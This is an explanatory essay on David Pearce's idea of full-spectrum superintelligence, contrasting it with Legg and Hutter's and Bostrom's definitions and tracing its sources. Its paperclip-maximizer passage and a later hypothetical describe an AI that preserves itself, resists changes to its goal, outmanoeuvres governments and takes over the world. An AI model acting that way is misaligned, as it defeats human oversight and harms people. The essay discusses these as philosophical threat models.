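# Full-spectrum superintelligence: the claim that a superintelligent mind must understand and share feelings

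## Two ideas of superintelligence

Full-spectrum superintelligence is the philosopher David Pearce's term for a mind that far exceeds human beings in both formal reasoning and the understanding of conscious experience. Pearce introduced the idea in a book chapter, *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), and later shortened it to the slogan "Turing plus Shulgin" in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020). Alan Turing laid the theoretical foundations of the digital computer, and Alexander Shulgin was a chemist who synthesised psychedelic drugs and tried them on himself. Pearce thinks that most people who write about superintelligence consider only formal reasoning, and that the omission matters morally because a mind with both abilities would care about every being that can feel.

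Suppose a machine can outplan humanity but has never felt anything. It designs better factories than any company, wins its negotiations, and anticipates whatever a government might do to stop it. It has read all the textbooks on pain and can predict to the second when a burned man will cry out. Under the standard definitions, this machine is superintelligent and its lack of feeling is irrelevant. Pearce would call it a savant, because it is brilliant within one part of reality but can't even investigate the rest.

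### The standard definitions

The usual starting point is a definition by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common since Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with some environment. Most imply a goal at which the individual can succeed or fail, and most stress learning, which suggests that the individual doesn't know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

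An agent, in this sense, is anything that takes in perceptions and sends out actions, so a dog can be one and so can a chess program. Since nobody can explain a goal to a dog, or to an arbitrary program, Legg and Hutter represent the goal as a stream of numerical rewards, much as an animal trainer uses food. They then turn the sentence into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers all the environments that a computer could generate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, and each extra bit in the program halves the environment's weight in the sum. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Hutter present the formula as an ideal that a practical test could only approximate.

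The formula has no term for what goes on inside the agent, and Legg and Hutter defend the omission. They discuss the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. They reply that understanding matters to them only so far as it affects measurable performance, and they say the same of consciousness and emotion. They don't deny that such things exist, and they add that if understanding improves an agent's performance in some well-defined situation, their measure already captures some of it.

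That conditional leaves room for Pearce's argument, and he does not reject the definition. He thinks "intelligence" is a folk concept that any definition can only stipulate, but he twice describes it in almost exactly Legg and Hutter's words. His complaint is about the environments. He argues that the hardest ones are conscious minds, which a system without experiences cannot explore. So the disagreement is partly about a word and partly about whether feeling affects what an agent can find out and do.

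In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe Legg and Hutter's account as an instrumental conception, one of several that a person might endorse. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also treats it as one candidate among several. But Gabriel and Ghazavi note that when computer scientists speak of artificial intelligence, they mostly mean something similar, a system that perceives its surroundings and picks the actions most likely to achieve a goal.

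The most familiar definition of superintelligence is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted wisdom and social skills among them as well as creativity in science. The Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* page, part of a wiki for AI safety researchers, dates the definition to 1997 and still uses it. Bostrom left open whether such an intellect would run as a computer program or as cultured brain tissue, for example, and whether it would have any experiences. Including social skills is at most a small concession to Pearce's side, because a machine could in principle show great social skill by predicting people well. Pearce disputes, among other things, whether it could predict them well enough without feeling anything.

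### The orthogonality thesis

Neither definition specifies what a superintelligence would want. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that intelligence by itself determines very little about what an agent wants. His orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that in principle an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" might have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

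In that sentence, "more or less" allows for a few combinations of intelligence and goals that may not be possible. A very dim system might not have enough memory to hold very complicated goals. An agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal is connected to its decision-making, which takes some processing power. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" marks the thesis as a claim about logical possibility. Bostrom notes that engineers might still find it hard to give a superintelligence the goal they chose.

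A larger qualification is that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, the skill of predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. Some philosophers think rationality requires more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, since his thesis is only about skills such as planning, and the man could still be a superb planner.

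Bostrom treats ethics in the same way. He argues that the thesis could be true even if objective moral facts exist and anyone who fully comprehends them must be moved by them, because an agent might have flawless instrumental rationality but lack a faculty needed to fully comprehend those facts. He prefers the narrow sense of intelligence because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a system that falls short of a richer standard of reason could still have a very strong influence on the world.

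Pearce could accept the point about the missing faculty almost unchanged, since an agent that plans flawlessly but cannot comprehend what pain is fairly resembles his savant. He differs from Bostrom over whether such an agent deserves to be called superintelligent, and over how much its planning could achieve in a world full of creatures whose behaviour depends on how they feel.

### The paperclip maximizer

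Bostrom illustrated his thesis with trivial goals. A machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. The last of these, the paperclip maximizer, has become the stock example in discussions of dangerous AI. Bostrom thought such goals would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

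The danger comes from a second thesis in the same paper, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Under this thesis, agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay in existence, because more paperclips will probably get made if it does. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it had a different one. And it can use matter and energy, which human beings need and are made of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you but has another use for your atoms, a line Pearce quotes in his slides.

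The machine in the story need not make a mistake. It may know that people dread what it is doing, and it can use that knowledge to anticipate their resistance. More intelligence would not make it give up its goal either, since by Bostrom's definition it would only become better at getting paperclips. Pearce regards the machine as a narrow mind, however powerful it is.

### Pearce and the abolition of suffering

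Pearce comes to superintelligence as a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to carry human beings past their biological limits, and the limit that troubles him most is suffering. His "abolitionist project" would use biotechnology, mainly genetic changes, to end involuntary suffering in humans and other animals. He argues that evolution has put us on a hedonic treadmill, a set of feedback mechanisms in the brain that keep pulling our mood back to a set point. He proposes to raise the set point. People's moods would still vary, and they could still tell a good argument from a bad one, but their lows would feel better than the best moments of life today. His *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* makes superintelligence one of three aims for a future civilisation, alongside very long life and very great happiness. Pearce is a hedonist about value, meaning he thinks pleasure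 and pain are what ultimately matter. He points out that a Buddhist or a follower of Aristotle could support the abolitionist project without being a hedonist. His argument about superintelligence depends much more on hedonism, because he takes pleasure and pain to be nature's measure of what is important and expects any adequate intelligence to be able to read it.

Phenomenal experience is what it is like to see red or have a toothache, and philosophers call its qualities qualia. A dentist can know which nerve is inflamed, what caused the inflammation and which drug will relieve the pain, without feeling the pain. Pearce insists that "I am in pain" reports a fact about the world, which he calls a first-person fact and considers as objective as the mass of the electron. Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. A toothache is very unpleasant, while the sight of a grey wall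 is nearly neutral.

In most philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without any experience. Pearce uses the word more broadly, for any information processor that behaves intelligently without having a unified conscious experience. His 2024 slides, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, include all classical computers and large language models such as ChatGPT in this category. He warns against picturing darkness inside such a machine, because darkness is an experience and he thinks the machine has no subject to experience it.

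Pearce's verdict on computers rests partly on a theory about quantum physics in the brain, which he admits is not a mainstream view. The concept of full-spectrum superintelligence does not depend on that theory. If a digital machine turned out to have unified experience, it would be as good a candidate as a biological brain. Pearce also accepts that unfeeling software could be powerful. The same slides define "artificial super-intelligence" in the ordinary way, as software that radically surpasses all humans in most or all intellectual tasks, and they include this kind of zombie as one ingredient of a full-spectrum mind, together with brain implants and genetically rewritten biological brains.

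### Three claims in one thesis

Pearce gives six criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence and argues for the whole package at once. His case rests on three claims.

1. Superintelligence requires phenomenal understanding, which means knowing experiences by having them or something like them.
2. Full understanding of what others feel includes empathy, so that a mind which completely grasped your pain would feel something matching it.
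3. A mind with both phenomenal understanding and empathy would act for the good of all sentient beings.

Pearce supports the first by comparing feelings with physics. Nobody would call a mind superintelligent if it could never learn the second law of thermodynamics, and he sees no reason to be more lenient about a mind that could never learn what agony is. He supports the second with mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He adds that anyone who supposes your agony doesn't matter has not adequately represented it. He supports the third by analogy with a person whose hand is in the fire, who pulls it out without first working out a theory of obligation. Pearce suggests that a mind which grasped every point of view would respond to all suffering in much the same way. He concedes that people can want happiness for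 themselves without wanting it for everyone, as Genghis Khan did. An impartial grasp of all perspectives is supposed to extend that concern to everyone.

A person can accept or reject each claim independently of the others. Someone might accept only the first, because a torturer who was once tortured himself knows very well what he is inflicting. Pearce considers a similar objection, that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. He answers that understanding comes in degrees and that sociopaths' understanding is shallow. Someone else might accept the first two claims but doubt the third, because a being that shared everybody's pain might want to stop feeling it, and numbing itself would be quicker than helping. Another person might reject only the first claim, calling the unfeeling planner superintelligent but still agreeing that a mind that felt what others feel would be kind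 to them. That person can accept the orthogonality thesis and has as much reason as Bostrom to fear the paperclip maximizer.

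## The six criteria

In his 2012 chapter, Pearce criticises how psychologists measure ordinary intelligence, then sets out six criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence. Many psychologists sum up a person's results across different tests in a single general factor, g. The psychologist Howard Gardner instead divides intelligence into several kinds, including linguistic, musical and interpersonal. Pearce dismisses g as "just a statistical artefact of our culture-bound IQ tests". He wants a theory that favours no race, species or culture and covers every possible form of consciousness.

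He says a full-spectrum superintelligence must bind what it senses into one experienced world, be a self, understand other minds, tell the important from the trivial, reason in many states of consciousness, and have formal intelligence, the ability to solve problems by following rules. He calls the list provisional and not exhaustive. The criteria also differ in kind. A test could measure some of these abilities, but being a self is a condition on a system's make-up, and telling the important from the trivial requires a value judgement.

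### One world, simulated in real time

The first criterion requires the system to solve the binding problem, which means joining features that it processes separately into unified experiences. The system must also run a real-time simulation of its surroundings that draws on several senses. Pearce thinks that nobody perceives the world directly, and he cites Bertrand Russell's remark that one never sees anything but the inside of one's own head. The room you seem to see is a model that your brain builds, and signals from your eyes and ears keep it in line with the real room. In a dream, the brain runs the model without that correction. He argues that a creature without such a model could not act intelligently at all, and he adds in his later paper that it couldn't even take an IQ test.

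Pearce's evidence comes from neurology. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, so they may see a hand or a cup but not the hand reaching for the cup. People with cerebral akinetopsia, or motion blindness, can see a car but not its movement. These deficits can be devastating, which is good evidence that an intelligent creature needs to combine features. They don't show that the combining has to be felt, because in human patients felt unity and useful integration break down together. A driverless car merges signals from its cameras and radar into one map of moving objects, and it can stop for a cyclist whether or not it experiences anything. Engineers can measure how well a system simulates its surroundings, but Pearce's binding criterion concerns what the system is, so no score on a driving test would establish that a car meets it.

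The simulation half has opponents too, and the printed version of Pearce's chapter refers readers to the roboticist Rodney Brooks for the contrary view. Brooks built robots that react to their surroundings without consulting a detailed inner model. Pearce grants that such robots can do well in well-defined settings but thinks they fail in open country. He contrasts AlphaDog, a clumsy four-legged robot of the time, with a bumblebee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed. The comparison is decent evidence that the bee had something the robot lacked in 2012, but weak evidence that this was experience, since AlphaDog may just have had worse software.

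### Why Pearce thinks computers cannot bind

Different groups of brain cells respond to a ball's colour, edges and movement, yet you see one red ball flying towards you. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce calls this local binding, and he calls the gathering of all your experiences into one subject global binding. He finds both inexplicable if neurons are separate objects that only send each other signals. In *All At Sea?* (2014), he imagines millions of Americans who each feel a pinprick and tell one another about it over a very fast network, yet nobody feels a continent-wide agony. By the same reasoning, a classical (non-quantum) computer could not have a unified experience even if each of its parts felt something, because it too consists of separate parts that exchange signals. Pearce conjectures that brains unify experience through quantum physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition,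 a combination of several possible states that physicists treat as a single state of the whole system. He also assumes non-materialist physicalism, the philosophical view that experience is what physical stuff is like in itself. If that is right, a superposition across the cells for "red", "round" and "moving" would be one experience of a red ball, and a rapid succession of superpositions would seem continuous, as the frames of a film do.

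The physicist Max Tegmark objects that superpositions in the brain don't last long enough. Interactions with the surroundings destroy them, a process called decoherence, and these interactions are frequent in a warm brain. Tegmark estimated that any large-scale superposition would last no more than about a ten-trillionth of a second. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, more than ten billion times as long. He also denies that there is a binding problem, because a thought could be a pattern across many neurons, as a wave is a pattern across water that only bobs up and down. Pearce replies in *All At Sea?* that a wave looks like one thing to a spectator, and the brain contains no spectator. He accepts Tegmark's timings and calls the argument from them "decisive" if non-materialist physicalism is false. If it is true, he says, a superposition is an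 experience however briefly it lasts. He proposes looking for the interference pattern of such superpositions in networks of neurons grown in a dish, but the necessary instruments don't exist yet. In the 2012 chapter Pearce concedes that most AI researchers regard such theories as "idiosyncratic at best", and in his later paper he describes the proposal as "little more than philosophical hand-waving".

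### A self, and other selves

The second criterion is "a self or some non-arbitrary functional equivalent of a person". Pearce means unity at a given moment, not a soul that lasts a lifetime. He gives dissociative identity disorder, severe schizophrenia and a personal computer as examples where this unity is in question. Without at least a fleeting self, he argues, there is nothing that could be intelligent, only "an aggregate of discrete algorithms and an operating system". A chatbot that answers thousands of people at once raises the same problem, because the intelligent thing might be the program, one of its conversations or the whole data centre, and it's hard to say why one answer is better than the others.

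His medical cases prove less than he wants. A person with dissociative identity disorder may be able to pass an exam in more than one of her personalities. It is then hard to say who is intelligent, but the intelligence is still there. The phrase "functional equivalent" also appears to allow an unfeeling system to meet the criterion, provided it has one memory and one set of plans. So the criterion is about how a system is unified, and is perhaps fairly mild. Legg and Hutter need a similar condition, because their formula scores an agent, and applying it requires deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins.

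The third criterion, perspective-taking, is closer to an ordinary ability. It includes higher-order intentionality, which is having thoughts about thoughts. Pearce's example is "he believes that she hopes that they fear that he wants". An examiner could tell people a story full of such beliefs, ask questions about it, and count how many layers they can follow. Pearce supports the criterion with the "Machiavellian ape" hypothesis, which traces human intelligence largely to the skill of modelling one another's minds. He also says that any realistic test for a social animal must cover social understanding and cooperative problem-solving. As Pearce words it, the criterion requires a skill but doesn't yet require anyone to feel another's pain as mirror-touch synaesthetes do.

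This criterion is in some tension with Pearce's wish for a theory that favours no species. A solitary creature that had never met a rival or a friend might be a superb physicist, but it would fail a test for social animals. Pearce could answer that a superintelligence has to cope with whatever the universe contains, including people. That seems right, but Legg and Hutter could make the same argument, since it is based on achieving goals in many environments.

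### Perelman and the calendar

Pearce's fourth criterion is "a metric to distinguish the important from the trivial". He asks what distinguishes savants who can instantly name the day of the week for any date in the eighteenth century from Grigori Perelman, the mathematician who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces that had gone unproved for about a century. Almost nobody could do either, but he answers that intelligence involves understanding what does and doesn't matter. In his view, IQ tests already assume such a metric, since somebody decided which puzzles deserve marks, and he wants that assumption made explicit.

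This is the criterion on the list that calls for a value judgement, and Pearce concedes that what matters is "hugely contentious", but his own example doesn't require one. Perelman's result was harder to reach than a savant's answer about the day of the week, and it applies to a whole family of spaces rather than one date. A program could estimate importance in that sense by checking how many other results a theorem helps to prove. Pearce is looking for something that matters in itself, and proposes pleasure and pain. The Perelman example doesn't help him there, because a great mathematician may have terrible judgement about everything outside mathematics.

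### Reasoning in a dream

The fifth criterion is the ability to navigate, reason and solve problems in many different states of consciousness. Pearce's examples include waking, dreaming, humour, introspection, bat echolocation and the effects of salvia and ketamine. A lucid dreamer shows this ability on a small scale, since he knows that he is dreaming and can think about it.

Having an unusual experience isn't enough. Pearce denies that taking psychedelic drugs is "the royal route to wisdom". He says that people who take them mostly become "babbling idiots" about the states they experience, though he credits them with more insight than people who have never had those experiences. To explain why, he imagines a tribe whose members are all blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and he becomes convinced that they are tremendously significant. Sighted people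 know he's right, but because his eyes don't work, he can't learn anything about the world outside from the colours he sees, and he sounds mad to his neighbours. Our ancestors evolved to use vision as a guide to their surroundings, but most drug-induced states never acquired such a use, so nobody has the concepts to reason about them.

Only part of this criterion can be tested. An experimenter could give a lucid dreamer a sum and have him signal the answer with agreed eye movements, or judge a bat's echolocation by how many moths it catches. If a state tracks nothing in the outside world, the experimenter has no correct answer to check against, and Pearce admits that there is no neutral medium of thought in which to compare such states. The criterion also restricts a system's physical make-up, because he thinks understanding a bat's world would require neurons like a bat's. He extends it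 to all possible states of consciousness, of which he suspects there are more than millions, and every human falls far short of that standard. His reason for the criterion is that a mind unable to investigate experience is ignorant of part of nature, but that reason would support a much more modest requirement.

### Formal intelligence and computing power

The last criterion is the pattern-matching, rule-following, mathematical and linguistic ability that IQ tests measure. Pearce calls it "autistic" intelligence because he thinks of it as blind to other minds. The label is a poor one, since autistic people vary widely in their abilities. He considers the ability itself indispensable to mathematics and the natural sciences, and necessary, though not sufficient, for a civilisation that could cure ageing, abolish suffering and travel to the stars.

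It is also the only item on the list that Pearce thinks more computing power will clearly speed up. His evidence is the progress of computers since ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s. He says the picture is "murkier" for the other five. Faster chips won't settle what matters, and if he is right about binding, they won't give a machine unified experience either. But engineers can train a system to get better at simulating a street or guessing what a customer wants, and more computing power lets them train it for longer.

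Pearce acknowledges the difficulty. He allows that people might "train up" an artificial neural network for such purposes, and he thinks it safest to be agnostic about whether robots will ever match humans at simulating the world or reading minds in most unrestricted settings. He can still consistently class chatbots as zombies, because he doesn't accept fluent conversation as proof of binding. A machine could therefore improve greatly on the measurable criteria without changing his verdict on it.

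### If the quantum conjecture is false

All six criteria could still be requirements if the conjecture were false, but Pearce would lose his main reason for thinking that digital computers can't meet them. Perhaps brains bind experience through some classical mechanism that nobody has yet identified. Engineers might then be able to copy it, and a digital machine could in principle have unified experience, a self and access to many states of consciousness. Or perhaps Tegmark is right that there was never a binding problem, in which case the first criterion would require only simulating the world. A machine that could do this would also have the foundation for perspective-taking, because in Pearce's account people understand one another by placing figures with their own points of view inside the world they simulate.

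Neither formal intelligence nor the demand for a metric of importance depends on the conjecture. But if that metric is pleasure and pain, a machine would still have to feel something to understand it.

The conjecture, if true, would not rule out all machines either. Pearce declines to say that only an organic brain could be a subject of experience, because he doesn't know what non-biological quantum computers might be capable of centuries or millennia from now.

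A harder problem for Pearce is that his answer to Tegmark is difficult to reconcile with the first criterion. To get round the timings, he says that a superposition would be an experience whether or not it did anything for the brain. But the first criterion treats binding as the foundation of intelligent action, and in his 2024 slides he calls it "our computational superpower". He therefore has to explain how experiences that last a ten-trillionth of a second could contribute to decisions that take a large part of a second. *All At Sea?* turns to quantum Darwinism, the physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory that interactions with the environment favour some quantum states over others, a little as natural selection favours some organisms. Pearce suggests that the same process leaves the brain with orderly experiences instead of psychotic ones, and he says that experiment will decide. Until it does,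 the evidence that binding is useful comes mostly from patients with brain damage, whose symptoms fit a classical brain just as well.

Pearce also argues from speed. He grants that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate the behaviour of any process that can be digitised, but he thinks a real one would be hopelessly slow at simulating a world as a human brain does. He compares the task to factoring a 1,500-digit number. Factoring is a special case, however, because there is a known quantum method for it that is far faster than any classical method yet discovered. Nobody has found a similar method for perceiving a scene such as a street.

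### A machine that only proves theorems

A machine could have abundant formal intelligence and still fail the other five criteria. Suppose a machine only proves theorems. Given a conjecture, it returns a proof or a counterexample faster and more reliably than any human. It has no cameras or microphones and keeps no model of its surroundings. It runs as ten thousand copies that share nothing with each other. It cannot represent what anyone wants, so a rival laboratory could keep it busy with useless problems for a year. It spends as much effort on trivia as on the Poincaré conjecture, and it has no experiences.

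Legg and Hutter wouldn't rate the machine highly either. Many of the environments in their sum require exploring, reacting in time or dealing with opponents, and it would be useless in them. So they can agree with Pearce that a brilliant specialist is not generally intelligent, and his complaints about savants and IQ tests don't distinguish his view from theirs.

Suppose engineers merge the copies into one system with one memory, and add sensors so that it can track everything that moves in a busy street. They also train it on human behaviour until it can bluff well at poker and detect other people's bluffs. Its score on Legg and Hutter's measure would rise steeply. It could now simulate the world and take perspectives, at least in its behaviour, and it would arguably have the functional equivalent of a self. But Pearce would still call it a savant, because it would have no unified experience,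 could not enter any state of consciousness, and would not understand that anything matters.

Pearce expects a superintelligence to discover a standard of importance, but Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't need to, because its rewards supply one. Exotic states of consciousness count in their formula only where some reward depends on them. An environment might reward correct answers about the effects of ketamine, and the improved machine might learn to give those answers from the reports of people who had taken it. Legg and Hutter would consider that a success, but Pearce would say that the machine still didn't know what the reports were about.

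### Winning by definition

A critic can object that Pearce's criteria assume his conclusion. If superintelligence requires unified experience and a grasp of what matters, an unfeeling computer fails by definition, and we learn nothing about what it can do.

Pearce replies that every definition of intelligence is a stipulation, including those that leave experience out. Whoever designs an intelligence test has to decide what counts, and that decision reflects the designer's values, culture and species. He misquotes Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary known for managing by numbers, to tell scientists to find ways of measuring what is important instead of making the measurable important. In his later paper, he also argues that a behaviourist who denies that subjective experience poses a well-defined problem has arbitrarily restricted what may count as an intellectual problem.

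Given this reply, nobody can refute Pearce by pointing out that the usual definitions don't mention feeling. But if definitions are stipulations, Pearce's refusal to call an unfeeling machine superintelligent doesn't refute Bostrom either. The bias of IQ tests is also a weak objection to Bostrom and to Legg and Hutter, because none of them defines intelligence by IQ.

We can test how much of the dispute is verbal by calling the improved theorem-prover a strong planner instead of a superintelligence. The change of name doesn't affect whether it could outwit a government. Pearce's case then rests on two claims that could turn out to be false: that an unfeeling system can't maintain a good real-time model of unrestricted surroundings, and that it can't read people well enough to get the better of them. Neither is true by definition, and he says himself that his argument for the superiority of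 biological minds "isn't decisive". If unfeeling machines turn out to do both things well, he can still call them savants, but the name will then mean only that they can't know what an experience is like.

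## Where the concept came from

Pearce set out his ethical programme, the abolitionist project, in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). His 2012 chapter on superintelligence added the claim that a mind which fully understood suffering would work to end it. He drew on the work of philosophers, psychologists and a chemist for this claim, and altered most of the ideas he borrowed.

Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the EA Forum's *David Pearce*. The movement's Transhumanist Declaration advocates the well-being of all sentience, including any future artificial intellects. In his lecture slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce treats this as the minimum condition for an advanced civilisation. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and Pearce, one of its most persistent critics, therefore came out of the same small movement.

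### Social minds and wider sympathies

The moral philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that evolution gave our ancestors concern for relatives and for anyone who returned favours, and that reasoning extends this concern to others. A man who defends his conduct to his neighbours has to give reasons they can accept, so he can't simply say that it suits him. Once he looks for impartial reasons, he has no good grounds for limiting his concern to his own tribe or species.

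Pearce cites Singer's book when he calls for an idea of "us" that includes all sentient beings. He thinks our circle of empathy expands "only slowly and fitfully", and he expects it to grow faster if people can perceive one another's feelings directly. In Singer's account, a person could conclude by reasoning that a pig's pain matters without feeling any of it, but Pearce thinks a superintelligent mind would care because it would feel the pig's pain as vividly as its own.

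David Pearce cites the "Machiavellian ape" hypothesis as evidence that social understanding is an intellectual feat. The hypothesis comes from *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), a collection edited by the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. They had watched a young baboon scream as if an adult female had attacked him, when she had only dug up a root. His mother chased the other female away, and he ate the root.

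Machiavellian intelligence, the kind seen in baboons, is an awkward starting point for the idea of a benevolent superintelligence. Pearce calls it "an egocentric parody" of the intelligence he wants, and he grants in his slides that partly understanding other people makes for better interrogators and torturers. He thinks the problem is egocentric bias, which evolved because it helped our genes. But all the evidence for the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis concerns biased minds, so it can't show whether an unbiased mind would be kind or merely better at judging everyone's weaknesses.

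Pearce used Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences as an argument against reducing intelligence to a single number, and as a precedent for counting the understanding of oneself and others as intelligence. The list in his chapter departs from Gardner's. It omits logical-mathematical intelligence, one of Gardner's original seven, and includes "naturalistic" and "existential" intelligence, which Gardner took up only after the 1983 book that Pearce cites. Gardner also held that the intelligences are fairly independent, so someone could be strong in one and weak in another. This fits Pearce's account of savants, but it also helps Bostrom's case. If the abilities are independent, a machine could become formidable at planning without gaining any understanding of people's feelings.

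### Experience as part of nature

Pearce's standard example of an alien mind is the bat, which he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel argued that a complete physical description of a bat would still leave us ignorant of how echolocation feels to it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he argued that trying to understand the world from no particular standpoint leaves something out, because particular standpoints are part of the world.

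Nagel used the bat to show a limit on what human beings can conceive, but Pearce thinks biologists might one day remove that limit by giving people the right neurons. He considers the bat a comparatively easy case, because echolocation already tells bats about their surroundings and a community of researchers could alter their own brains to have the experience and then compare notes. In the slides, he also changes the meaning of Nagel's phrase "view from nowhere", using it for an impartial view that takes in all possible minds.

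Pearce's belief that experience is part of the physical world comes from Michael Lockwood and Galen Strawson. Physics describes how an electron behaves, including how strongly it resists a push and which particles it attracts, but not what an electron is apart from its behaviour. In *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989), Lockwood developed Bertrand Russell's suggestion that we do know what some of the activity in our brains is like in itself, because that activity is our own experience. Strawson's *Realistic Monism* (2006) went further, arguing that experience is physical and could not arise from ingredients wholly without experience, so at least some of the world's basic ingredients must already have it.

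Pearce calls this "Strawsonian physicalism". His verdict on computers depends heavily on it and on his views on binding, but his account of superintelligence assumes much less. When he argues in the chapter that a mind ignorant of agony is ignorant of nature, he assumes only that mental states are identical with physical states, which many materialists who think Strawson is wrong also believe.

### Shulgin's experiments

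Alexander Shulgin contributed a method for testing new compounds. He would make one, take a dose far too small to have an effect, and raise it over separate trials until he noticed something. If the result seemed interesting and safe, a small group of friends tried the compound and compared impressions. He and his wife Ann published the recipes, doses and reports in *PiHKAL* (1991) and *TiHKAL* (1997).

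Pearce sees these books as the beginnings of an experimental science of consciousness, a field he describes as "pre-Galilean, perhaps even pre-Socratic". He would rather alter genes than use drugs, because drugs wear off and their benefits don't accumulate. Experimenters can also have terrible experiences, so in *An Organic Singularity* he proposes raising people's hedonic set point so far that bad trips become physiologically impossible. Researchers could then explore unfamiliar states of mind safely.

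The safety measure has a drawback that Pearce doesn't discuss in these texts. An investigator who cannot suffer cannot investigate suffering first-hand, although agony is his main example of something a superintelligence must understand. He comes close to raising this problem at the end of the earlier slides, where he asks whether posthuman empathy will consist only of sharing one another's joys. If it does, posthumans would understand our misery about as well as we understand echolocation, unless they remembered misery or were willing to make exceptions.

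"Turing plus Shulgin" also joins two bodies of knowledge, one much more exact than the other. Turing defined computation precisely enough for mathematicians to prove that no computer can ever solve certain problems. Shulgin left careful notes, but no theory yet predicts what taking a new molecule will feel like.

### From slides to slogan

Pearce revises his texts online for years, so their dates can mislead. "Humans and Intelligent Machines" is dated 2012 but mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which took that name only in 2013. In the web copy of the chapter, which he revised as late as 2016, Pearce calls CRISPR gene editing a "gamechanger". The printed chapter doesn't mention CRISPR, and only that version is good evidence of what he had written by 2012.

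The undated slides on empathetic superintelligence are probably from 2011 or 2012. The most recent work they cite appeared in January 2011, and they link to the Singularity Institute at the web address it used before it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They already contain much of the later theory, including the claim that IQ tests ignore social understanding, the pleasure-pain axis as the source of all importance, mirror-touch synaesthesia, and a godlike mind that weighs every point of view. They don't use the phrase "full-spectrum" or mention the binding problem or Shulgin.

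In the slides, Pearce names competitive male dominance as the greatest underlying source of war and catastrophic risk, and looks for ways to make people friendlier. He considers MDMA (ecstasy), which can produce intense trust and affection, but notes that the effect is brief and that heavy users may become less empathetic afterwards. He prefers genetic changes, such as choosing embryos with gene variants linked to empathy. He also asks whether the equivalent of a "hug drug" could tame a hostile machine. He answers that it probably couldn't if minds resemble conventional computer programs, but finds the idea more plausible if they resemble neural networks or quantum systems. He later became much less open to the idea that a neural network could have feelings.

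The earliest securely dated use of "full-spectrum superintelligence" is in the 2012 chapter. The phrase also appears in *An Organic Singularity*, a set of undated slides. There is no sign that other abolitionists arrived at it independently.

Pearce's chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a book about the "singularity", a predicted upheaval in which intelligence far beyond our own transforms civilisation. In the book's overview, Eden, Moor and colleagues, including Pearce, divided such predictions into two kinds, one about self-improving software and the other about human beings who enhance themselves. Pearce's chapter opens the part on posthumans, so the book presented full-spectrum superintelligence as the goal of a biological future, in competition with the artificial minds discussed in earlier parts.

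Pearce later simplified his presentation in "Humans and Intelligent Machines", reducing the six criteria to the two kinds of mastery named in the slogan. By 2024 he was applying the idea to ChatGPT and taking a firmer position. In 2012 he had been agnostic about what robots might achieve. In his 2024 slides, he calls the whole realm of experience "computationally inaccessible" to digital machines, though he expects AI to overtake unenhanced humans soon in speed, memory and learning. The two positions can be consistent, since a machine might read people well without feeling anything, but his emphasis has shifted from limits on machines' abilities to limits on their knowledge.

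Andrés Gómez Emilsson did much to spread the concept through his blog, Qualia Computing. The blog's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2016) reprinted the criteria from Pearce's chapter. Later that year, in the blog's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence*, Gómez Emilsson quoted Pearce's reply to his question about empathy and added his own account. He suggested defining intelligence as the ability to explore, compare and use alien states of experience "for computational and aesthetic purposes". He added the aesthetic purposes, which make the definition less dependent on pleasure and pain.

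Gómez Emilsson also concedes, where Pearce resists, that an AI could take over the world without realising that anyone in it is conscious. The AI he imagines designs nanotechnology and predicts human behaviour well enough from past observations, so it doesn't need to experience what humans feel. He considers it fair for safety researchers to worry about such a system, and objects only when they treat its kind of intelligence as the whole of intelligence. His position is more cautious than Pearce's because it doesn't depend on an unfeeling machine being defeated.

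### The printed commentary

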